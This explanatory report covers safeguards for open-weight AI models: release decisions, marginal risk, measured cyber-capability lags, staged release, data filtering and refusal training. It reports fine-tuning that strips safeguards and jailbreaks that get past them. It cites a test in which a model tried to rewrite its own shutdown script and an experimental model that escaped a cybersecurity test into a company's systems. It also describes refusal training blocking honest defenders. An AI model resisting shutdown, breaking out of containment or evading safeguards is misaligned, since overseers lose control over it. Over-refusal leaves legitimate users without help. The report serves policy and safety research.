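# Transparent safeguards for open-weight AI models across borders

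## What changes when a model's weights are published

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight AI model, which are the numbers it learned in training. Foundation models are general models that others adapt to their own tasks. According to *AI openness*, the OECD's summary of a primer for policymakers, open-weight models made up more than half of the commercially available foundation models in 2025, with developers in the United States, China and France in the lead. Publishing the weights gives a capable model to people who could never have afforded to build one. It also ends the developer's control, because anyone with a copy can run it unobserved, retrain it and pass it on, in any country, and neither the developer nor a government can recall it.

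Much of a hosted model's safety comes from the company's control of the servers, which are the only way users can reach the model. For open-weight models, developers and governments need other protections that outsiders can inspect and that still work in whichever country a copy ends up. Nobody has yet settled how far such protections can go, or whether states could agree on one standard for them.

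### Weights, hosting and open source

A language model turns a user's text into numbers, passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and predicts the next piece of text. It then repeats the process for each piece that follows. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out more or less random, and training adjusts them until the predictions are good. The weights end up storing the model's knowledge and its behavioral tendencies, including its tendency to decline certain requests.

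OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models. The larger model has 116.8 billion weights in a 60.8 GiB file, which fits on a memory stick and runs on a single high-end graphics chip. The smaller one runs in 16 GB of memory, so a decent laptop can run it. Training the larger model took 2.1 million chip-hours, or about 240 years on one chip, but copying it takes only as long as downloading the file.

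With a hosted model, the user sends text and gets text back, but the weights never leave the company. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale of access. It starts with models no outsider can access, followed by chat applications, programming interfaces, and interfaces that let customers fine-tune a model, meaning train it further on their own examples. Next come models with downloadable weights, and last are models whose developers also publish the training data and code, with no restrictions on use.

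Open-source AI in the strict sense belongs near that far end. The Open Source Initiative, whose definition of open-source software is the standard one, asks that anyone may use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. To make those freedoms useful, it also asks for the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Most of what people call "open source" AI falls short of this. Meta's Llama models, for example, come without training code and under a restrictive licence. Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, calls the phrase "an imprecise but evocative shorthand". Legal definitions differ again, and they can determine a developer's duties.

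### One harmful request, two routes

Suppose someone wants a hosted model to write a program that breaks into a company's network. They first need an account, and the host may ask who they are. An input filter, usually a separate, smaller model, then checks their message for signs of misuse. If the message gets through, the main model may still refuse, as its developer trained it to do. If the user has found a jailbreak, a wording that gets around the refusal, an output filter checks the answer before it reaches the screen. If the answer also gets through, the host still has a record of the conversation and can notice the pattern, ban the account and fix the weakness for all users.

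None of these layers is fully reliable. Anthropic, a US developer, wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it suspects no provider can currently achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks. Its strategy for Fable 5, a hosted model, was to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive and to catch the rest through monitoring. For that monitoring, it required customer data to be kept for 30 days.

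Now the same person downloads an open-weight model and asks again.

| Step | Hosted model | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Account check | The host decides who gets in | None |
| Input filter | Runs on the host's servers | Runs only if the user installs it |
| Trained refusal | Lies in the weights | Still there, until someone trains it away |
| Output filter | Runs on the host's servers | Runs only if the user installs it |
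| Monitoring | The host can see patterns of use | Nobody outside sees anything |
| Ban | The host closes the account | There is no account to close |

Built-in safeguards are protections that lie in a model's weights and travel with every copy. A model's refusal of a request is one example. Missing knowledge is another, and OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of the gpt-oss training data so that the models would have less of it to reveal. Surrounding safeguards, such as filters, work outside the weights. A developer can publish a filter alongside the model, which is worth doing for users who want one, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call such tools trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. Built-in safeguards can be removed too. They report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of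 open-weight text models specifically to switch safeguards off, and they argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. If they are right, a built-in safeguard can at most make its removal laborious. How laborious depends on its tamper resistance, the degree to which it survives deliberate changes to the weights.

Honest users lose protection too. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a test by the safety organisation Concordia AI in which a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of runs without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with them. A firm that downloads a model with this flaw and adds no guardrails of its own gets something like the unguarded version, even with no attacker involved. OpenAI similarly warns that some users will have to add safeguards to match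 those in its hosted products. DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 accordingly requires separate approvals for hosting a model and for publishing its weights.

Hosted models are also vulnerable to fine-tuning. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites experiments from 2024 in which fine-tuning removed the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model, as well as from the open-weight Llama 2. The paper argues that restricting open weights therefore does not address the deeper weakness. But a company that sells fine-tuning can inspect the training examples, refuse the job and withdraw the altered model afterwards, whereas no one can do any of this with a downloaded copy.

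### Why nobody can take a release back

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluation found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Casper and colleagues compare this case with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. If a similar flaw had turned up in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected file and asked people to use it.

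A site like Hugging Face can delete a model, which stops many casual users from getting it, but people who already have copies can keep them and upload them elsewhere. Fixes may not reach every copy either, because each user decides whether to install them. Many users have only a derivative model, made by changing the original's weights, and it may have a different name but still contain the original's flaw.

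The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) notes that developers whose weights leak, like those who publish theirs, cannot shut down what others build with the weights. A developer can therefore recall a hosted model only if its weights have stayed secure, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025.

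Developers therefore have to judge whether a model is safe before they release it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) draws the strict conclusion that a developer must not release a model if it cannot do so safely, and calls for concrete, testable criteria for deciding. This conclusion is easier to accept for a model well ahead of everything already available than for one similar to many existing models. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, so many capable models are already available.

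### What openness is good for

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model, which is also a large part of its appeal. A hospital can run one on its own machines without sending patient records to another company's servers. The OECD gives health care and national security as the cases where this matters most.

Users can also change the model to suit themselves. Developers adapt open-weight models to minority languages, legal drafting and medical notes, work that the original developer might never have found worth doing. Singapore has built its national model on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The saving is considerable, given that a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train. It shows in the market as well: Hall cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight. (OpenRouter's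 customers are developers who shop around, so the share across all users is probably lower.)

Researchers need a model's weights to study what happens inside it as it answers, or how much retraining its safeguards can withstand. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with making independent safety research on a near-frontier model possible. Published weights also help people defend against cyberattacks. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but these refused to analyse some of the malicious code, just as they would for an attacker, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

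Published weights also give users independence from a few suppliers. This benefit was rather abstract until June 12, 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. They stayed off for 18 days, according to the R Street Institute's *Model Panic*. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, recount that the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model the day after the order and advertised it as free of borders. They read the release as a response to the order. No laboratory trains such a model overnight, so the order can at most have changed the timing and the sales pitch, which was a good one.

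The independence is partial, though. An analysis in Lawfare quotes Malaysia's description of Chinese open-weight models as "something you can control", but argues that the weights are useless without other components, which are far more expensive and which China is also glad to supply.

### Oversight that needs a switch

Anthropic complied with the June order, but called it a misunderstanding and maintained that other public models could find the same software flaws. The order could take effect within hours because one company held the weights and ran the servers. If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, the same order would have changed nothing for people who already had the weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) starts from the premise that after publication the developer has no control left for a government to direct, and export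 controls can work only at other chokepoints.

Most existing oversight gives duties to a model's developer or provider, on the expectation that this company will still be in charge of the model when something goes wrong. In Graylin and Rosenwasser's comparison, the European Union requires developers of the most capable general models to assess risks, run adversarial tests and report incidents. China requires a security assessment and a filing before a company offers a model to the public. The United States has a voluntary review before release. With open weights, a developer in one country may publish a model that someone fine-tunes in a second country and a firm runs in a third. Bengio and colleagues find it unclear who should answer for harm from the modified version.

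People draw opposite conclusions from this. If a model turns out to be dangerous, a working off switch is very valuable, and publishing the weights permanently removes it. But a switch that one government can use is itself a risk to everyone abroad who relies on the model, as customers found in June. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley whom Hall interviewed, doubts in any case that holding back American developers would keep comparable capabilities from malicious actors once others publish their models.

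### Seeing the model and seeing the evidence

Advocates of open weights often cite transparency as a benefit, but the word can mean two things. One is access to the model itself, which lets outsiders run, probe and retrain it. The other is access to the evidence that the model is safe: which tests the developer ran, how it ran them, what it found, and why it considered the results good enough.

Publishing a model's weights and being transparent about its safeguards are separate choices. Fable 5's weights are secret, but Anthropic says that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, which tests advanced models for the British government) and several private organisations joined its own staff in attacking the safeguards before launch, for thousands of hours in total. A developer can also publish weights while saying little about how it made or tested the model. Outsiders can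 then run any test they like, but the Open Source Initiative points out that without the training code or intermediate checkpoints, auditors cannot replicate the model's development, which makes it hard to trace the source of a bias. Casper and colleagues describe a similar problem. Filtering dangerous material out of training data seems to have worked in some models and failed in others, but they find the cases difficult to compare because developers often don't report how much data they removed. They conclude that the field needs openness about research, methods and evaluations, "not just weights".

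Transparency gives outsiders a chance to find mistakes, but someone must then be able to act on them. Publishing a model's weights or test results does not protect anyone by itself. A model with published weights will still answer a harmful request if nothing in those weights prevents it, and publishing a failure rate of 40% does not lower it. Access to the weights can even help attackers, who may use an open model to look for weaknesses in similar closed ones. A transparent safeguard, in the useful sense, is a protection that works and whose design, tests and results outsiders can inspect.

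### Four questions for any release

1. **Does the protection survive copying and change?** An account check fails at the first copy. A trained refusal survives copying but perhaps not an afternoon of fine-tuning, so tests on the unmodified model settle only half the question. OpenAI went further with gpt-oss-120b: it fine-tuned the model as an attacker might, and concluded that even then the model stayed below its "High" threshold for biological, chemical and cyber capability.

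2. **Can someone outside the developer's company and country check it?** OpenAI did not release those attacked versions. Anyone who doubts the result has the original weights to work with, but must repeat the fine-tuning, probably with less skill and computing power. Country matters because a developer's own government may have reasons to want the model to succeed, or to fail.

3. **Do authorities in more than one jurisdiction accept the result?** A Chinese filing shows that a service passed a review in China. A regulator in Brussels may give that no weight at all, in which case the developer has to prove the same thing twice, perhaps by different tests.

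4. **Can anyone act if it fails later?** For a hosted model the host can. For an open-weight model the developer can publish a warning and a better version, sharing sites can remove the file, and inference providers, the companies that run other developers' models for customers, can stop serving it. None of them can reach a copy on a private machine.

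## Deciding whether the weights may be released

A developer with a finished model can publish its weights, delay their release, give them only to selected people, or keep them private. To choose, the developer has to work out who might use the model to do harm and how, what those people could do with it, and how much of that they could do without it.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) turns these steps into a procedure that sorts models into three zones. A green model poses broadly acceptable risks even with its safeguards removed, so the developer may publish it in full. A yellow model calls for a staged or restricted release. A red model crosses a limit that the developer set in advance, for example on cyberattacks or biological weapons, and its release stops until a new evaluation. The framework leaves the final judgment to developers,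 including Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, whose staff wrote the framework with staff from Concordia AI.

The condition for green is stricter than it looks, because Tse and colleagues want developers of open-weight models to judge the most dangerous version that a well-equipped outsider could make from the weights. A company that hosts a model can instead judge the whole system, including its filters and account checks. An ability that a host could control may therefore be too dangerous to release in open weights.

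### Naming the attacker

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Developers are also vague about who would misuse them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reviewed the published safety policies of twelve developers. The start-up Magic described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Other companies wrote "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without explaining either term, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no attacker. DeepSeek and MiniMax, which publish their weights, have said little publicly on the subject.

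Zhang proposes that developers describe an attacker by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field (such as virology), organisation, infrastructure, money and time. They would write this profile before testing, much as medical researchers register their analysis plan before a trial. The profile affects even small choices in a test, such as how many attempts a model gets at a task. Someone with three months and a large budget can make a hundred attempts, so a test that allows five may miss what that person could do.

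Attackers also help one another, which makes it harder to rely on a single attacker profile. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers with one machine, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to the model developer's. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. It therefore makes sense to assume a strong attacker when assessing whether the safeguards will survive, and a weak one when assessing what the stripped model adds to a person's abilities.

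### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what people can already do:

*marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it*

Releasing a model that writes convincing phishing emails adds little risk if a dozen free models already do so, but releasing the first model that can break into a company's network unaided may add a lot. Zhang credits the idea of judging a model by the risk it adds to Kapoor and colleagues (2024). *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks, so the added risk has to be measured in absolute terms.

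The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) applied this test in its 2024 report on open weights. In the chapter *Public Safety*, the agency found that no current language model, open or closed, helped people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons more than the internet did. It added that information may not be the main obstacle, since an attacker still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. It called the marginal risk of cyberattacks uncertain and thought help with phishing and other deception might matter most in the near term. It also identified benefits for cyber defence, safety research and outside auditing.

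These judgements were about 2024 models, and the evidence has since changed. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial in which novices using several leading models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices with only internet search. Answering questions is still very different from making a weapon, so NTIA's point about laboratories holds, but its comparison with the internet no longer does. Its view of cyberattacks became outdated even faster.

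### The rising baseline

The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that every release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a limit on each increase puts no fixed limit on the total. For example, if a rule let each release add up to 2 units of risk, ten releases could add 20 units without breaking it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls comparing open-weight releases with earlier ones "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

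A common reply is to keep marginal risk but first set a limit on total risk that nobody may exceed. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the edition before the one by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, recommends this order to avoid a "boiling frog" scenario. It also points out that the baseline can fall as well as rise. If software companies fix their weaknesses and DNA suppliers screen their orders, the same model can do less harm than it could a year earlier. But someone has to check that the defences have improved, and a developer eager to publish is not the best person to judge that.

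Once earlier releases have used up the allowance, a fixed ceiling would also block a new model that adds nothing to what anyone can already download, even though blocking it would protect nobody. A sensible rule would apply the ceiling only to releases that add something.

Evaluators must also decide which alternatives to include in the baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns against counting the models that competitors are expected to release, because each company could then justify its own recklessness by the recklessness it expects from others. Whether to include closed models is harder to decide. Tse and colleagues set the amount of scrutiny by comparing a model with the best closed ones: the most intensive testing for a model that exceeds them, standard tests for one that equals them, and lighter checks for one well below. But the host's safeguards may keep an attacker from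 using the best closed model. The baseline should therefore be the help an attacker could actually get, which may be much less than the best model can give.

### How far open-weight models trail

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) is the fullest public measurement of the gap between open-weight and closed models. The institute tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro and looked for earlier closed models that had done about as well.

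One part of the study consisted of 70 narrow tasks in skills such as finding software flaws, working out how a program functions from its compiled form, and breaking ciphers. AISI graded the tasks by the experience a person would need: 18 were for someone technical but new to security, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) per attempt.

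The other main test was "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. To take it over, a model must complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

On the narrow tasks GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, at all four levels of difficulty. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, so the lag is:

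*June 2026 − February 2026 = 4 months*

On the network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under 7 months earlier, in November 2025. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks, a lag of 5 months, but on the network it fell short of Sonnet 4.5, a weaker closed model released 7 months before V4-Pro. AISI estimates the overall lag behind closed models at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

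The open-weight models were also cheaper. A full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, while V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so real costs may differ. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, though this helps only if the model sometimes gets past the step where it usually stalls.

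AISI lists several limits to its study. It made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it probably understates their capability slightly. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-defended company. When a model stalls, AISI cannot tell from the results whether the model lacked hacking skill or failed to keep track of a long plan. AISI has fewer networks than narrow tasks and treats the network results as weaker evidence. The study covers only cyber capability, so it does not estimate the lag for biology.

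In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps AISI had recorded. The July study could not show how soon open-weight models would follow, but later measurements give some idea. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also tested GLM-5.2 in July and agreed with AISI on its cyber ability, but matched its overall ability to that of a model from December 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, on the research group Epoch AI's index. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, an advocate of openness, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) cover general ability. AISI's December paper, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), used three new networks with stronger defences.

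| Source | Open-weight model | What it measured | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Narrow cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Network attack | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | 6 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September | Leading open-weight models | General ability | About 4 months |
| AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Network attacks | About 5 months |
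| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | 64 days |
| Raschka, December | Amazon Ergo | General index | 175 days |

The gap in cyber ability between open and closed models seems to have held steady since the summer, while the abilities that anyone can download have grown a great deal. Kimi K3.1 Pro was two months behind on a general index and about five on network attacks, so no single figure suits every purpose. A lag in months also doesn't show how large the difference in ability is. NIST reports that the earlier Kimi K3 never ran its own code on a target in 41 attempts, while the most cyber-capable models succeeded in 20 on average. All these lags are measured from a closed model's public release, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

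GLM-5.2's marginal risk also depends on the choice of baseline. In June 2026 it was behind the best closed models, so it appears to add no risk when compared with them. But V4-Pro, the comparable open-weight alternative, was roughly one Opus version weaker on the narrow tasks and clearly worse on the network, so GLM-5.2 was a real improvement for an attacker who could not get past Anthropic's safeguards.

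### What defenders can do with the interval

AISI calls the lag a preparation time. Trusted defenders can find and fix weaknesses first if they can use a powerful closed model before attackers can download a similar one. Anthropic tried this by giving Mythos Preview to selected defenders under the name Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. GLM-5.3, which can also build complete attacks by itself, followed in August, about four months after Mythos Preview.

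A fix for a security flaw protects nobody until users install it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) studied this delay in Firefox. Mozilla publishes corrections to the browser's code before the update reaches users. GLM-5.3 read these corrections, worked out which flaws they repaired, and built attacks on six recent Firefox releases. For about $1,000 of computing, it could produce a web page that let an attacker read files and steal saved passwords from anyone who opened it. This makes updating quickly as important for software makers as finding flaws quickly. They could also hold back the public correction until the update is ready, though this would make their development less open.

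Organisations that write no software can use the interval for ordinary work, such as replacing old systems and installing updates promptly. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has been urging them to do this and to use AI in their own defence. The interval may still be too short. So many critical vulnerabilities came to light in October 2026 that people began to call it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, thought this was when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. He also thought that overworked emergency teams were a sign that the system was working, since they were busy making repairs. A wave of disclosures can come from defenders as well as attackers, so the number alone does not show which side is ahead.

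### Releasing in stages

*Beyond the Binary*, by three researchers at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes tiers between publishing everything and publishing nothing, in which a model becomes more open as the evidence for its safety grows. Most models would remain open to all. If a model exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, only researchers with checked credentials could download it, under security rules like those of the UK Biobank, which shares medical data with approved scientists. Other people could use the model in a sandbox, a closed environment for experimenting without getting the weights. Some future models might not fit safely into any open tier, which would leave most of the world without them.

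Some tiers would preserve more control over the weights than others. A sandbox keeps the weights in one place, so its operator can still shut off access. A controlled download gives users their own copies, and a single leak would turn it into a full release. A licence is weaker still. *Beyond the Binary* notes that Meta's terms prohibited military use, yet its models were allegedly used in Chinese military work. The scheme also costs money, because someone has to vet applicants and run the sandbox for years, and a developer that publishes weights for free may not want to pay.

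Z.ai tried a short version with GLM-5.3, which has the same base as GLM-5.2 and owes all its gains to further training. In the model card, *GLM-5.3*, the company wrote that cyber capability had "developed faster than we expected". According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it therefore announced in August 2026 that it would hold the weights back for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. It gave selected security partners access first and published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* cites a researcher at Concordia AI, who said this was, to his knowledge, the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying weights.

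The delay gave partners some notice, but the safeguards were still weak when the weights came out. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, used simple techniques to get past them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The two-week delay was also much shorter than the months that Glasswing's defenders had. A delay helps most when the developer says beforehand what has to happen before it ends, such as repairing a certain number of flaws or having the safeguards pass a test, because a fixed date alone lets the weights come out even if nobody is ready.

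### Fixed thresholds, comparisons and who decides

Many large developers have adopted if-then safety policies. If a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, for example, the company promises to add protections or not release it. A fixed threshold does not rise with each new release, and outsiders can read it in advance. But it binds only the company that wrote it. *Beyond the Binary* describes how Anthropic flagged its closed model Opus 4 as potentially high-risk in 2025, while DeepSeek published an update of R1 that did better on general benchmarks. General benchmarks do not measure weapons risk, so the two models may have differed in that respect. If a rival has already published an equally dangerous model, holding back a second one gives up its benefits and prevents little harm.

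Marginal risk accounts for this, so it depends heavily on the choice of baseline. A threshold is hard to apply when test results are uncertain. In February 2026, after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction, and it expected this to become harder to rule out. Zhang quotes the computer scientist David Krueger, who says tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe." Someone must therefore decide what to do when the tests are inconclusive. For a hosted model, releasing it and watching closely can be reasonable. A mistaken release of open weights would be permanent, which is a good reason to delay when the possible harm is very large and no comparable model is already available.

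The two methods work best together, with a fixed ceiling for the worst harms and an assessment of marginal risk for decisions below it. The ceiling must also suit more than one country. Tse and colleagues argue that the same model can be acceptable in one society and unacceptable in another, depending on how well each can withstand attacks. But published weights reach every society, including those whose hospitals run old software and have nobody to update it. A developer that considers only the defences of its home market will underestimate the risk.

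Developers now mostly decide for themselves whether to release weights. They know their models best, but they gain from a release while others bear much of the harm, and they can easily choose a baseline that suits them. *Beyond the Binary* proposes that government safety institutes lead the work on thresholds and test methods, with help from specialists in fields such as biosecurity and perhaps from security agencies. But governments have their own interests, and the institutes have different priorities. Singapore's concentrates on particular applications, while the UK's concentrates on the most capable models. It would be better for several institutes to agree on the ceiling and the date of the baseline before anyone knows which company's model would be affected. Outside testers could then measure the model, and the developer would remain free to choose among the options below the ceiling.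 No such arrangement exists yet. Zhang notes that public bodies in both Britain and the United States have recognised withholding weights as one of the strongest safeguards, but finds no clear mechanism for implementing it.

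## Building protections into the weights

A developer that plans to release a model's weights can still choose what goes into them at several stages of training. In pretraining, the longest stage, the model learns to predict trillions of tokens of text and acquires most of its knowledge. A shorter stage, called mid-training or annealing, continues with better and more specialised text. Post-training then makes the model useful, partly by showing it good answers and partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader rewards its successful attempts at tasks. Developers filter text before the model trains on it, while refusal training and most attempts to delete knowledge come at the end of training.

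Researchers measure tamper resistance by how much further training it takes to restore an unwanted ability. They count this training in tokens or in steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after a small batch of text.

### Filtering the training data

Developers can filter dangerous text out of the training data before the model learns from it. Tse and colleagues consider this one of the strongest protections for open weights, since nobody can reactivate an ability that the model never had. Filtering also avoids the difficulty, shared by every later method, of removing knowledge the model has already learned.

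O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Deep Ignorance* by training several language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens, and the models differed mainly in what the researchers had removed from the training text. The researchers wanted to keep out knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. Real weapons knowledge would be dangerous to work with, so they used technical facts about subjects covered by the public question set WMDP-Bio, such as virus genetics, as a harmless stand-in.

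Their filter has two stages. The first searches each text for keywords that a language model drew from 24,453 biology documents. Texts with fewer than two of these keywords, which make up more than 90% of the total, go straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled examples checks the remaining texts and removes those that are actually about the unwanted subjects. Because the keyword search leaves relatively few texts to check, the classifier used only 0.83% as much computing as training the model.

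The researchers preferred removing too much to removing too little. For pretraining, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword list flagged, 8.42% of the total. One version used the classifier in the annealing stage, where it roughly halved the share of documents removed. The filtering must have removed a good deal of harmless biology too, but the team found no loss on standard tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. They warn that removing so much text may have effects that such tests miss.

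WMDP-Bio scores can overstate what a model knows. Each question has four answers, so guessing should score 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. It also ran a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others, and on that version the filtered models did no better than chance.

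The team then attacked its own models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text the filter had removed. After 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, the filtered models still showed substantial resistance, more than ten times as much as the best post-training methods in the comparison. Harmless fine-tuning on encyclopaedia articles restored none of the filtered knowledge. This matters to firms that want to adapt a model for their own work without making it more dangerous.

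The attack was small in absolute terms, taking 17 hours on two chips, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone who can run a hundred steps can almost certainly run thousands. They think the main obstacle may be finding good text to train on. Making WMDP's harmless question sets and documents cost over $200,000, and a collection of dangerous material should be harder to assemble. If they are right, filtering mainly raises the expertise an attacker needs. That would stop many novices but not a state programme with its own virologists, who could write the material themselves.

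### Where filtering falls short

A model can use information it never learned if that information is in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and asked each one twice, once alone and once with the summary attached. The filtered models answered well when they were given the summary. This weakness matters in practice because an assistant that searches the web can supply such passages by itself.

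How much this helps an attacker is uncertain. Someone who can find the right paper could simply read it, and in that case the model adds little. But human experts search a technical literature much better than novices do, and Casper and colleagues think the same may hold for models: one with no background in virology may not know what to look for, or what to make of it. They know of no direct test of this in large models. (Casper and O'Brien worked on both papers.)

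Filtering also works for some kinds of harm and not others. Removing toxic text from the training data has sometimes produced models that were easier to provoke into harmful answers, even after refusal training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works when the harm depends on specific knowledge rather than behaviour. Exact technical facts come from a small set of documents, and a model that was not trained on them cannot produce those facts. A model needs no particular facts to be abusive or to agree to a harmful request, and it may need some examples of bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it.

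Even for knowledge, Casper and colleagues find that filtering out a whole field of science or engineering has worked better than filtering out a niche topic. They also cite OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss, in which filtering proved ineffective. They list many practical difficulties, including that web text comes in hundreds of languages, classifiers make mistakes, and larger models may learn from smaller traces. A developer has to decide on filtering long before it can test the finished model or decide on its release, so it may not discover that the filter failed until the end of a very expensive training run.

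Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter more precisely by removing individual tokens and keeping the rest of the document, so less harmless material is lost. They accept that filtering is a blunt tool for knowledge with both good and bad uses, but judge it the safer option while post-training safeguards remain weak. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), their filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in larger models, up to 1.8 billion weights. This is somewhat reassuring on the question of smaller traces, although today's leading models are about a thousand times larger.

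Developers of biological models, which are trained on genetic or protein sequences instead of text, have also mostly chosen filtering. Evo 2's training data excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other complex organisms, and ESM3-open's excluded a large set of viral proteins. The developers made both exclusions before anyone had tested how much retraining this kind of safeguard can withstand in biological models.

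### Refusal training

Refusal training changes how a model responds to harmful requests without removing its underlying knowledge. The developer collects harmful requests, pairs them with refusals, and trains the model on these pairs until it is likely to refuse. Reinforcement learning can do the same by rewarding refusals. The method takes little compute compared with pretraining, and it covers harmful behaviour that doesn't depend on particular facts, such as writing threats.

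Refusal training makes a model less useful mainly because the model also refuses honest people whose requests resemble an attacker's, as Hugging Face found when it investigated a break-in to its systems. A developer can reduce the problem with better training examples, but a request to explain how a piece of malware works reads much the same whoever sends it.

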